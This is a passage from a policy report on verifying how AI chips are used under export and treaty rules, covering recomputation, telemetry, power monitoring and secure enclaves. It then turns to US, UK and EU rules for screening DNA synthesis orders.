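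The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) describes the rule as a logical extension of the controls on selling chips. The rule's preamble cites models that help with weapons of mass destruction, cyber-espionage, stealing algorithms and disinformation as examples of the danger. Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) says the underlying idea is to treat remote access like the diversion of a chip. BIS's press release for the rule, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), says that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote and directed the rule. WilmerHale takes this unusual statement as a sign that officials disagreed about whether to issue it.

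The argument for consistency is strong for training. A model trained in Johor can be copied to Shenzhen in an afternoon and works just as well there as one trained on smuggled chips. It makes little sense to prosecute people for moving 1,000 H100s to China while letting the same customer use 10,000 of them in Johor.

A rented chip is easier to supervise than a smuggled one. The operator knows that the customer exists, can keep records of its use, and can cut it off if BIS objects. Egan and Heim noted this advantage in 2023. If BIS refuses most licences, some Chinese customers will probably turn to Chinese chips, and others to smugglers or shell companies. If it grants licences with conditions, it could learn more about large Chinese users than it did when they rented freely. The rule permits either policy, and BIS has not said how often it expects to approve applications.

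## Checking what chips compute: technical proposals and trials

The US rule of November 2026 does not require a data center to check whether a customer that says it ranks videos is really training a language model. Researchers have proposed several ways to check this, and since 2024 they have tried some on real chips. Most of the proposals concern future treaties under which one country would check another, but a cloud company could use some of these methods on its customers.

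### Declared and undeclared work

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper for the research institute RAND, start from declarations. An operator declares its chips and what it has used them for. A verifier then has to confirm that the declared work is as declared, and that no undeclared work exists. This comes down to four questions:

- Did the operator really do the work it declared?
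- Does that work comply with the rule?
- Did the declared chips do anything else?
- Does the operator have other chips that it didn't declare?

A cheater will exploit whatever the verifier is worst at checking. Hidden clusters are a serious problem in China, which has an unknown number of smuggled chips, because a verifier can't measure the power use of a cluster it doesn't know about.

Baker and colleagues describe six "layers" of verification, each of which could in principle answer all four questions:

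| Layer | What the verifier observes | What has to be trustworthy | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | Signed logs of the chip's activity | The chip's designer, maker and basic software | Basic versions are on sale, but a capable state could probably hack them |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips | The taps, which both sides would vet | Needs research and new devices |
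| Analog sensors | Power use and other physical signals, plus reruns of declared work | The sensors, their seals and a separate computer for the reruns | Needs research and new devices |
| Whistleblowers | Reports from staff | Enough employees willing to report a violation | Could start soon |
| Interviews | Answers from staff | The interviewers' ability to spot a lie | Could start soon |
| National intelligence | Intercepted messages, informants, hacked files | The agency, whose evidence outsiders can seldom check | Already common in arms control |

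The paper covers only large-scale computing, meaning thousands of advanced chips running for several months. Monitoring smaller clusters would require more precise methods and intrude on many more people.

### Recomputing random parts of a training run

During training, developers regularly save copies of the model, called checkpoints, so they can resume after a crash. To make a run verifiable, the developer would also record the code and data it used between checkpoints. It would then give the verifier a hash of each file, a short string that changes if anyone alters the file.

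The verifier picks some of these segments at random. For each one, a trusted computer loads the first checkpoint, repeats the training on the recorded data and compares the result with the second checkpoint. The developer must hand over the hashes before it learns which segments the verifier has picked. Otherwise, it could prepare honest records for only those segments.

If a share p of the segments is false and the verifier checks n of them, the chance of finding at least one false segment is

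1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With 1% of segments false and 300 checks, this gives

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

The arithmetic is the same as for servers missing from a data center. The total number of segments makes almost no difference, so the method suits very long runs.

For example, a 90-day training run on 10,000 H100s with a checkpoint every ten minutes has 12,960 segments. If 1% of them are false, the developer has used the whole cluster for something else for nearly 22 hours. At 40% of the chips' peak speed, that is about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, or 3% of the EU AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. To hide 10²⁵ FLOP in this run, the developer would have to falsify about a third of the segments, and ten random checks would then detect this 98% of the time. Sampling is therefore much better at enforcing a limit on very large training runs than at finding a small job hidden inside one.

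The checks take a lot of computing. A verifier with 1,000 trusted H100s would need about three weeks to repeat 300 of these segments. If the developer saved a checkpoint every minute, the segments would be shorter, and the verifier would need only about two days to repeat 300 of them. But each checkpoint of a model with a trillion parameters takes up at least 2 terabytes, so the developer would have to store about 260 petabytes instead of 26.

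All these figures hold only if the samples are drawn from all the work. If the developer leaves a week of training out of its records, the verifier can't sample that week, however many segments it checks. The verifier can check that each segment begins exactly where the previous one ended, but this won't reveal a second job running alongside the first. Detecting a second job requires separate evidence of how much computing the chips did in total.

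A rerun may also differ slightly from the original even when no one has cheated. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits, and these differences can build up. The verifier must therefore allow a margin of error, which a cheat may try to exploit. Baker and colleagues list detecting code and data designed to pass such reruns as an unsolved problem.

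### Checking which model wrote an answer

A verifier can check inference by checking the model's answers, since inference produces no series of checkpoints. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It scores all the possible next tokens, and the software then picks one at random, weighted by those scores. In *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025), the provider and the verifier agree on the seed, the number from which a computer generates its random choices. A verifier with a trusted copy of the model can then predict nearly every token. In the paper's tests, more than 98% matched exactly.

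The researchers tried to detect when a provider had secretly replaced the agreed model with a compressed version, which is cheaper to run. With 300 tokens of output, their method distinguished the two almost perfectly, scoring above 0.999 on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. The provider doesn't have to do any extra computing. The verifier has to run the model on a sample of answers, but processing finished text is often three to five times faster than generating it. Small changes in settings were harder to detect when the provider and the verifier used different chips.

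A stricter alternative is a cryptographic method called a zero-knowledge proof, which can show that a provider ran a model correctly without revealing the model's parameters. It is far too slow for everyday use. Karvonen and colleagues cite an estimate that producing a proof for a single 2,000-token answer from a fairly small model would take about 18 days, after 23 days of preparation.

Customers could use the faster method now to check that a cloud company is running the open model they paid for. A government could use it to confirm which model produced the sampled answers, but not to find out what else the provider's chips were doing.

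### Telling training from inference

To find undeclared work, a verifier needs evidence from the chips themselves. Training and inference leave different physical traces. In each training step, the chip runs data through the model, works out how each parameter contributed to the error, and updates the parameters. Inference only requires running data through the model. Working out the parameters' contributions takes about twice as many operations as running the data through the model, and the update causes a brief dip in power use.

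*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) describes a way to detect AI training from nine readings that Nvidia's chips already provide, including power, temperature and memory use. Rahman and Tajdari recorded these readings once a second while running 162 different jobs on nine types of chip, then trained a program to recognize which jobs were AI training. The program was right 98.2% of the time, and the method did not measurably slow the chips. An earlier method based on much more detailed readings made jobs at least 13 times slower.

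The two researchers then disguised training in 20 ways and tested the program on each disguise without first showing it that one. Accuracy on the hardest jobs fell to between 43% and 87%. The program also mistook about 3% of non-training jobs for training, so a cloud company running 1,000 such jobs would get about 30 false alarms.

This method seems best suited to cloud companies, because a customer can't easily alter the readings when the company controls the operating system on its servers. But an operator that wants to deceive a government could falsify the readings or replay old ones, unless tamper-resistant hardware in the chip prevented it. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence already collects several of the same measurements.

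A sensor outside the chip avoids that problem. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 AI models and 25 other kinds of work. Their program distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models that were new to it. They also tried four ways of disguising training, which slowed it by 28% to 69%. The program recognized at least 99% of the training under three of the disguises. Under the fourth, it recognized 48% to 88%, which rose to at least 98% after the researchers added a test for a brief dip in power.

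Both of these programs learned from examples of training. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, instead recorded only the permitted work on an H200 and looked for anything different. His monitor caught all 188 bursts of training that he had hidden among inference, usually within about three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours, though the chip was idle for most of that time. At the same rate, inspectors monitoring 10,000 chips would get more than 1,100 false alarms an hour. Kimpson also did not test the disguise that had given the other researchers the most trouble.

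The monitor depends on accurate recordings of the permitted work. When Kimpson left the idle chip out of his recordings, the monitor almost always treated idleness as a violation, so an inspector would have noticed the mistake. If the operator secretly trains a model while the inspector is making the recordings, the monitor may learn to accept training and fail to flag it later. Kimpson recommends supervising the recordings and regularly running some known training to check that the monitor raises an alarm.

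Putting a probe on every chip would be expensive, and a single power meter for the whole data center would be simpler. When thousands of chips train one model, they calculate together and then pause to exchange results about once a second, so the building's power use rises and falls rhythmically. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a program that follows this rhythm even when it drifts. In five-minute recordings, the program detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs and wrongly flagged 1% of the other recordings. The most effective disguise hid training in up to 73% of recordings, but the program still caught at least 87% of these disguised runs over a whole day. In small tests, that disguise roughly doubled or tripled the computing needed to train a model equally well.

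These power recordings came from a simulation. Nobody has yet shown that the method works on a real data center, where cooling systems and thousands of unrelated jobs share the same power supply. Other machines that work in a regular cycle could also cause false alarms.

### How much work a power meter can miss

A verifier may also want to know whether the declared work accounts for all the electricity. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), Kimpson, Baker and Graham write the total energy as

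E = (r₁ × C₁) + (r₂ × C₂) + E₀

C₁ and C₂ are the numbers of declared and hidden operations, r₁ and r₂ are the energy used per operation of each kind, and E₀ is the energy used for everything else, such as cooling. The meter measures only E. The operator declares C₁, but the verifier doesn't know the other values exactly.

The energy a chip uses per operation varies with its settings and the numbers it is multiplying, so an operator can hide work within that variation. Suppose 100 declared operations could take anywhere between 100 and 150 units of energy. An operator that does them with 100 units can use the other 50 for hidden work, and the total will still be within the range expected for the declared operations.

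The researchers measured these ranges on Nvidia's A100. In the worst case, the meter could not rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the machine's declared capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because hidden work may use shorter numbers, which the chip processes faster. A more realistic method of cheating still hid at least 41%. If the verifier could rerun the declared work under the same conditions, and the operator accepted further restrictions, the figure fell to 5.9%.

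A power meter is therefore a poor check by itself but useful when combined with recomputation. Even 5.9% of a 10,000-chip cluster is equivalent to 590 chips, enough to run many copies of a large model.

### Network taps and guarantee processors

The traffic between chips is a third source of evidence, which a tap on the cables could record for comparison with the declared work. Baker and colleagues think operators could add taps to existing data centers, but nobody has yet worked out how to prove from the traffic that a cluster did only what its operator declared.

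Regulators could also limit the speed of the connections. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants an international halt to the development of more powerful AI, suggests this in the *Summary* of its 2024 report on verification. A limit would make large-scale training much slower but leave many inference jobs almost unaffected. But developers are getting better at training over slow connections, so a limit might not work for long.

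A more ambitious device would control the traffic as well as record it. In a 2025 report for ARIA, a British government research agency, James Petrie and three colleagues described one they call a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG. A small "guarantee processor" sits beside the AI chip in a sealed case that reacts to tampering. Data entering and leaving the chip passes through the processor, which checks it against agreed rules. The processor could, for example, count the operations in a training run and sign a report of the total, or stop the chip from exchanging data with more than a set number of other chips.

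The small processor does much less work than the AI chip, so MIRI expects it to be easier to secure. Its rules could also be updated without replacing the chip. But the strongest versions would require new hardware around every AI chip, and the case would have to withstand tampering by a government that had years to study it.

A device that can block a computation is open to the same objection as a kill switch. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. This would protect operators from a single hostile government, provided the parties are independent of each other.

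### Secure enclaves and two pilots

Many of these checks require someone to handle a company's model, data or code, which are often its most valuable secrets. Confidential computing is meant to protect them. The chip sets aside a protected area, called a secure enclave, that the machine's owner should not be able to read. Each party sends encrypted files there, for use only by a program that all the parties have approved. Before the parties release the keys, the hardware provides an attestation, a signed statement of which software is running. The parties receive the agreed result, which may be only a pass or fail.

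In 2024 OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, tried this on an Nvidia H100 with the UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) and Anthropic. Anthropic supplied GPT-2, a model anyone can download, and the institute supplied test questions from five rows of a public biology dataset. These stood in for a model and questions that would be secret in real use.

A researcher first wrote the test program using made-up data. Both organisations read and approved the code, and the enclave then ran it on the files. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that this took 28 minutes. The computer needed 71 seconds, and the rest of the time went on people agreeing what to run, with everyone on the same call. The researcher could also see the model's design, which a company would normally want to hide.

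In 2026, OpenMined repeated the exercise with model parameters and test questions that were actually secret. Google DeepMind supplied Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a commercial model. Singapore's AI Safety Institute and AVERI, a research institute that studies AI auditing, tested it with unpublished questions. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) explains that the evaluators couldn't see the model's parameters and Google couldn't see the questions. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* acknowledges that the 2024 pilot had not achieved this two-way secrecy.

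The second pilot is good evidence that a company will let outsiders test a commercial model this way. It is weaker evidence that the setup is secure, because Google owned both the model and the cloud service that hosted the enclaves, and nobody reported trying to break in. Both pilots tested only how a model answers questions, not what the companies' other chips were doing. MIRI adds that a verifier would need proof that the model in the enclave is the one the company uses, because the company could otherwise submit a weaker one.

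### Inspectors and employees

Inspectors could do some of this work without new technology. MIRI suggests that they could visit data centers to count chips, look for signs of tampering and install cameras. They could begin almost immediately if a government let them in. The technical methods also need inspectors, for example to check that a power sensor is on the right cable.

Employees may know much more than a visitor can see. Operating thousands of chips for months takes engineers, technicians and managers, any of whom might report a secret project. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes one of the most readily available options but can't say how well they would work. A government could try to prevent such reports by giving a secret project to a few loyal people or threatening anyone who talked.

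### Verification between rival states

The United States can threaten to withhold new chips from a data center in Johor, but it has much less power over data centers in China. A treaty between the two countries would have to let each check the other. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford report, Harack, Trager and colleagues conclude that states could not verify compliance with rules on data-center computing today but could do so after five years of serious effort. They are much less hopeful about verifying rules on AI in weapons, because armies are unlikely to let rivals examine their weapons.

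The Oxford conclusion rests on deliberately pessimistic assumptions. One is that developers will learn to train large models across many small data centers with little loss of efficiency, which would prevent inspectors from concentrating on a few giant buildings. MIRI also worries about this, and it doubts that power measurements and similar indirect evidence would be reliable against a determined state. It recommends tracking individual chips and developing more secure ones. It also suggests making chips that can do inference but not training, so that verifiers would not have to distinguish the two.

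MIRI's statement that inspections could start almost at once refers to counting and guarding chips, while the Oxford timetable is for checking what they compute. Aaron Scher co-wrote both reports, so their agreement provides less support than it would if they were independent. Their five-year estimate is an informed guess, and the trials so far have involved single chips, simulations and cooperative companies.

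The main political objection is that no government will open its most sensitive computing to a rival. Inspectors could learn military secrets or help their own country's companies copy a model. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that evaluators need privacy too, because an evaluation is hard to trust if their work isn't protected. A test for knowledge of biological weapons may contain dangerous information, and a developer that sees the questions in advance can train its model to pass.

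In *AI Verification*, Harack (2026) argues that a computer program can keep secrets better than a human inspector. Both sides can read all of its code beforehand to make sure it reveals only the agreed result, whereas an inspector can't be made to forget what he saw. Harack accepts that today's confidential computing would probably not withstand an attack by the United States or China, because companies developed it for commercial use.

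For computing that involves state secrets, Harack proposes a neutral data center that both countries guard and inspect. Each country's own chips produce hashes of their data and calculations as they run. The country later takes the selected files to the neutral center, where a computer confirms that they match the hashes, runs the agreed tests and releases only the results.

This answers the fear of leaks well, but both countries would also have to trust the chips in the neutral center. American companies design most of the leading ones, so China would have reason to suspect hidden flaws. Baker and colleagues say researchers still need to develop methods for checking that a finished chip matches its published design. The hashes cover only the chips that produce them, so each country would still need another way to look for secret data centers.

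### The same arithmetic for different purposes

An alarm from Kimpson's monitor means only that the chip is doing something its operator did not declare. The alarm was on 99.8% of the time during harmless non-AI work. The monitor also reacted to a training program that threw away every update and so produced no trained model.

The company that ranks videos would be hard to catch for a similar reason. The exempt recommender system also has to be trained, so a test that separates training from inference could give the same result for it as for a language model. The operator would need to see the code or the model to tell which one the company was training.

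Seeing the code does not always show what it is being used for. The engineering firm in Johor might use the same fluid-flow software for oil reservoirs and for missiles. If it declared the software and its input files accurately, a rerun would match in both cases. An expert might recognize the shape of a rocket nozzle in the input files, but only if the firm or the operator let the expert see them. Checking which model wrote an answer has the same weakness, because an approved model can also write fraudulent emails.

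Training data can provide evidence of a model's purpose, and a program in an enclave could search it for weapons designs or, in biology, for forbidden genetic sequences. But much data has both civilian and military uses. Chang Guang's satellite pictures could also have been used to map crops, and the evidence of a military purpose came from the company's stock-market filing. Chang Guang's computing job was also far smaller than the large-scale computing that Baker and colleagues have in mind.

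Governments can avoid part of the problem by writing rules about things a verifier can measure, such as the number of operations in a training run or a model's score on a safety test. Baker and colleagues warn that a developer may obey such a rule without achieving what the government wanted. For example, a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP would block a large medical model but allow a small model used to choose bombing targets.

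When a rule depends on intent, documents and witnesses are usually better evidence than measurements. An engineer at the Johor firm would probably know that the client was a missile programme, and the contract or the payments might confirm it.

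## Screening DNA orders: the rules and how compliance is checked

Someone who designs a dangerous virus or toxin on a computer usually needs physical DNA or RNA with the right sequence to make it, and many laboratories order theirs from specialist companies. In synthesis screening, these companies check the ordered sequence and the customer. They can notice a dangerous design without knowing which computer produced it or whether the customer used AI. Many companies already screen orders voluntarily. In November 2026 the US government adopted a policy under which it will test the companies, but only researchers with federal funding have to buy from those that pass.

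### From a text file to a vial

DNA is a chain of four kinds of units called nucleotides, so biologists write its sequence using four letters. A customer sends a sequence to a company, which builds the molecule and ships it. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces the concern about misuse to 2002, when scientists made poliovirus by chemical synthesis. Private companies took the first steps to prevent misuse.

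Software checks each order first. Under the US framework of 2024, it had to examine every stretch of 200 nucleotides, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025). These stretches overlap, and each starts one nucleotide after the previous one, so an order of 1,000 nucleotides contains 801 of them. The software compares them with the sequences of known pathogens and toxins. Many programs also compare the protein that the DNA would produce, since different DNA sequences can produce the same protein. A stretch linked to a dangerous pathogen or toxin is called a sequence of concern.

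Suppose a vaccine researcher at a university orders a gene from a tightly controlled virus. The screening software flags the gene, and an employee reviews the match. It could be a false alarm, because dangerous organisms share many genes with harmless relatives. The 2024 framework let companies exempt matching sequences that posed no known risk.

If the match is real, the company investigates the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the gene, according to *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* by Gammack, an executive at a DNA company. In this example, staff might confirm that the university employs the researcher, that the parcel is going to its laboratory and that its safety committee has approved the work. US guidance from 2023 recommends checking everyone who will receive a sequence of concern, including the final user, according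 to *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening* by ASPR, the US health department's office for emergency preparedness. Checking only the buyer would not be enough, because a purchasing office or distributor may order for someone else. After these checks, the company fills the order, refuses it or reports it to the authorities.

The ordered sequence is much better evidence than a reading from a server's power cable, because it describes the material the customer will receive. But it doesn't show the customer's purpose, since a vaccine developer and a terrorist could order the same gene. The company can tell them apart only by who they are, where they work and how they explain the order. The company would struggle to catch a university scientist who lies about the purpose of an order.

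A customer who is refused may also just go to another company. Monrad and colleagues at Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that funds biosecurity projects, therefore want better ways to pass warnings to law enforcement (*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, 2026).

### Machines that make DNA in the buyer's laboratory

A benchtop synthesizer makes DNA in the user's own laboratory. The user buys the chemicals and types in the sequence, so no outside company receives an order that it could check. The manufacturer can still check who buys the machine and design it to check each job.

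The 2023 guidance recommended both. The 2024 framework also covered sales of these machines, and the November 2026 policy goes further. New machines will have to refuse any job that government-tested screening software has not authorized, and may run offline only in limited circumstances, according to *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* by NTI, a Washington non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats.

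This control resembles the guarantee processor that researchers have proposed for AI chips, and it has a similar weakness, because the owner has the machine and plenty of time to tamper with it. A government laboratory can confirm that a new model blocks a forbidden job, but that test can't show that every machine sold will still block one three years later.

Older machines are a bigger gap. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University told *Science* that the policy covers only new machines, although laboratories already own many that someone could misuse. Her comments appear in a Chinese summary of the *Science* report, 王's *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (2026). The policy encourages manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy machines back but doesn't require it. Gronvall also pointed out that scientists can alter existing DNA in many ways without ordering or making new DNA. Monrad and colleagues consider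 secure benchtop machines essential to their strategy, but as far as they can tell, no one works full-time on securing them.

### Voluntary guidance and a stalled framework

The US health department published its first screening guidance for DNA companies in 2010 and revised it in 2023. Companies could ignore both versions without penalty. Many of the larger companies belong to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group whose members follow a common screening protocol based on government guidance. Gammack calls this useful but "largely an honor system".

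In October 2023 President Biden's executive order on AI called for stronger controls on synthetic DNA. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) responded with a framework on April 29, 2024. Anyone who received federal funding for the life sciences would have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, from companies that followed the framework, according to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*.

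Rutgers, a state university in New Jersey, gave its researchers a list of the companies' six duties. A company had to publish a statement that it complied, screen orders, screen customers, report suspicious orders, keep records for at least three years and protect its data. The framework did not regulate the companies directly, so one that sold only to private customers could ignore it without consequence.

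The duties were to begin on April 26, 2025. Nine days later, President Trump signed an order giving OSTP 90 days to revise or replace the framework. The White House's July 2025 AI Action Plan again presented screening as a critical safeguard, according to AEI's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech*. But the deadline passed on August 3 without a replacement.

In a letter on June 24, 2026, Senator Jon Ossoff asked OSTP's director, Michael Kratsios, whether one existed. Ossoff noted that more than 400 days had passed since the order and that it was still "unclear" whether OSTP had produced anything (Ossoff, 2026). He also asked whether the office needed new powers from Congress.

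Meanwhile it was hard to tell which rules applied. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* described the Trump administration as having "nixed" the 2024 framework, but *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* (Ram, 2026) treated the framework's next stage as still due on October 13, 2026. From that date, companies were to look for sequences that are dangerous because of what they do, even if they don't resemble anything on a government list. Eleven days before the deadline, the government had not issued its promised guidance on how to do this.

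### The policy of November 2026

The White House issued the replacement, the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening (NSTM-6), on November 5, 2026, fifteen months late. The United States did not yet have a working system in December 2026, because the policy's duties take effect in stages over 340 days. The last should begin in about the second week of October 2027.

The policy still depends on research money. Recipients of federal life-science funding, and anyone to whom they pass the money on, must buy from certified "Adherent Suppliers". According to NTI, a supplier qualifies if it meets these conditions:

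- It screens every order of 50 nucleotides or more, using software verified by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's measurement agency.
- It verifies its customers.
- It reports flagged orders that it cannot resolve.
- It keeps records for at least eight years.

The screening software will also send reports of flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI. This removes some of the supplier's discretion, which could matter if a salesperson does not want to lose a customer.

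A researcher who buys from an uncertified supplier can lose federal funding immediately and be barred from receiving more for up to five years. One researcher's violation can also count against the whole university. This gives universities a strong reason to control purchases centrally, though Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects a lot of extra work for their biosafety officers.

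The policy also links compliance to the False Claims Act, which prohibits defrauding the government and lets private citizens sue on the government's behalf and keep part of any money recovered. A laboratory manager who knows that colleagues are buying from an uncertified supplier may therefore have a financial reason to expose them. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would similarly reward people who report smuggling.

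A supplier that serves only private customers faces no comparable risk. According to NTI, the policy says agencies should implement it in a way that "encourages its applicability to all synthetic nucleic acid orders", but NTI finds no provision that would achieve this. Many suppliers sell to both universities and private companies, and some may find it simpler to screen everyone, as Esvelt hopes. He worries most about skilled individuals acting alone, who may have no federal grant to lose.

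NIST has to write the standards, maintain the list of sequences of concern and test both software and suppliers. The policy makes these duties "subject to the availability of funding". Drew Endy of Stanford University considers the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but warns that NIST has a lot to do in a short time and may not get the money. If NIST falls behind, there could be too few certified suppliers when the purchasing rule takes effect, and agencies would have to choose between delaying research and delaying the rule.

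### Declarations and test orders

The 2024 framework relied on suppliers to attest to their own compliance. Molecular Assemblies' *Attestation to White House Nucleic Acid Screening Framework*, for example, states that the company "self-attests to complying" and will update the statement if anything changes. Such a declaration has some value, because a company that lies in writing takes a legal risk. But the framework let each company choose its own software and called for NIST standards only where they existed, so a company whose software missed half of all dangerous sequences could publish the same statement in good faith.

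An independent tester can check a supplier's screening by placing orders that the supplier should flag. If the supplier misses one in ten of these, 20 test orders have an 88% chance of exposing at least one failure, by the same arithmetic as for servers missing from a data center. If it misses only one in a hundred, the chance falls to 18%. A modest number of tests will therefore expose careless suppliers, but supporting a claim of near-perfect screening takes hundreds.

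Test orders also have to look ordinary, because a supplier that recognizes a tester's name or address can screen that order more carefully than usual, just as smugglers prepared for announced visits by relabelling servers. Testing the software alone isn't enough, because staff could approve orders that it had flagged, much as managers at Super Micro allegedly worked to get compliance holds lifted. NIST plans to test suppliers as well as their software to catch this.

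A passing result can also go out of date. An October 2025 study in *Science* found that some AI-redesigned protein sequences could evade screening software in computer tests, and screening companies released fixes before the paper appeared, according to Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*. A supplier that passed in September 2025 and never installed the update would have kept its certificate but lost some of its protection. Monrad and colleagues warn that AI agents may require further updates. The new policy calls for a review at least every four years, which would be far too slow for the software, so much depends on how often NIST repeats its tests.

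Honest customers need to know which suppliers have passed, but criminals could use the same published results to find those that have not. Sentinel Bio's goals for 2030 include keeping enough uncertainty that a bad actor can't easily find a company that would let an order through. NIST could publish the names of certified suppliers without publishing what each one missed. That would hide the weaknesses of certified suppliers, but criminals could still work out which companies are missing from the list.

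### What the Senate bill would change

The *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (S. 3741), a bill in the U.S. Senate, would extend screening to private customers. Senators Tom Cotton, who also introduced the Chip Security Act, and Amy Klobuchar introduced it on January 29, 2026. The bill would cover anyone who makes synthetic DNA or RNA and sells it to people in the United States, wherever the seller is based. It would also cover companies that make and sell synthesis machines, and those that resell them.

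The definition would not cover an American company that sold only to customers abroad, and it apparently would not cover a reseller of DNA that another company had made. NTI wants Congress to cover both.

The Commerce Department would have one year to write the rules and would have to review them at least every two years. The rules would require companies to screen orders against an official list and to verify customers' identity and legitimacy. The department could use a faster procedure to add newly discovered threats to the list provisionally.

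The department would set up a conformity assessment system to check that companies carry out these duties. Auditors would check whether each company had properly examined its orders and customers. At random intervals, testers would also try to get past the screening. A company that failed would have a grace period to correct the problem, after which it could lose its approved status. Recipients of federal money could then no longer buy from it.

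The attorney general could sue a company that broke the screening rules or gave false information about its compliance. A court could order the company to stop and could impose damages of up to $500,000 on an individual or $750,000 on a company or other organisation. The bill doesn't specify whether a company that left 1,000 orders unscreened would face that maximum once or 1,000 times. If it applies only once, a large supplier could probably absorb the penalty and would worry more about losing federally funded customers. The penalty clause also refers to a grace period in a subparagraph that doesn't exist.

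The bill also deals with split orders, in which a customer divides a dangerous sequence among several companies so that none of them recognizes it. Esvelt describes this as a weakness of the new policy, particularly for pieces shorter than 50 nucleotides. Monrad and colleagues report that screening only gene-length orders is no longer adequate because techniques for assembling short pieces have improved. S. 3741 would require companies to be able to send information about suspicious orders to a shared system that would look for pieces that belong together. The Commerce Department or an independent organization would run it. The US rule on rented computing has no such system for rentals split among several providers.

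How well this works would depend on what companies have to submit. The bill mentions orders for "potential sequences of concern", but a supplier might never submit an order for a piece that looks harmless. Commerce would need to define the term broadly enough to cover such pieces, without collecting every laboratory order.

The bill sets no period for keeping records, although auditors need old orders to find out what a company let through. An open letter of June 2026 had called for record-keeping as well as screening. Its signatories included the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, along with leaders of American DNA companies, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). Commerce could presumably set a retention period in its rules.

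A House bill on the same subject, H.R. 10197, was introduced on August 31 and went to the Energy and Commerce Committee, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026). In mid-November NTI urged lawmakers to combine the two bills and pass the result early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027. Bills not passed by then lapse, and their sponsors must reintroduce them.

### Rules in Britain and the European Union

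*Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) compares the American efforts with initiatives in the United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand. The British government published screening guidance for companies and their customers in October 2024. It is voluntary, like the American guidance of 2010 and 2023.

The European Commission went further in December 2025 by proposing a Biotech Act that includes screening duties. It would become law only if the European Parliament and the member states' governments approve it. Like S. 3741, it would apply to companies based on where they sell, whoever funds the customer's research. National authorities would do most of the enforcement, so the quality of the checks could vary between countries.

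| Rule or proposal | What would count as non-compliance | Who might detect it | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| US guidance of 2010 and 2023; UK guidance of 2024 | Not following official advice | Nobody has a duty to look | No legal penalty |
| US framework of 2024 | A funded researcher buys from a company that doesn't follow the framework | The funding agency | Research funding at risk |
| US policy of November 2026 | A funded researcher buys from an uncertified supplier, or a supplier neglects its duties | NIST's testers, funding agencies, informants | Loss of funding and up to five years' ineligibility; a supplier could lose its certification |
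| S. 3741 | A company selling to US customers fails to screen orders or customers | Auditors and test buyers | Up to $500,000 for individuals and $750,000 for others |
| EU proposal of December 2025 | A company selling in the EU fails to screen | National authorities | Penalties under national law |

Under the November policy, an American university could lose its funding for buying DNA from a British supplier that does not screen orders, but the supplier would not have broken any British rule by ignoring the guidance.

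### Cost, secrecy and foreign suppliers

DNA companies complain about the cost of screening, but many want the government to make it compulsory. Gammack writes that screening is expensive, delays some orders and sometimes means turning away revenue, while a competitor that skips it may win the sale. If every company had to screen, careful ones would no longer be at a disadvantage. Major American suppliers have endorsed screening legislation for the whole US market, according to NTI.

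Their support is good evidence that large companies can operate under the rules, but weaker evidence that small ones can. Software and legal advice cost a company with 20 employees nearly as much as one with 2,000, so a strict rule could also protect big suppliers from new competitors. Hopkins lists regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes rules to its own advantage, among the risks. AI companies also have an interest in these rules because, as ChinaTalk notes, screening mainly burdens DNA suppliers and costs AI developers little.

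Much of the expense comes from paying people to examine flagged orders. In a hypothetical example, a company receives 100,000 orders a year, its software flags 1% of them, and each flagged order takes an hour to resolve. The reviews would take 1,000 hours, or about half of one person's working year. If more sensitive software flagged 10%, the company would need five people. S. 3741 is meant to limit this work by exempting clearly harmless products from customer checks and allowing faster reviews for universities and other institutions with a good record. Faster reviews would make screening cheaper, but they would also make a university account more attractive to someone with bad intentions.

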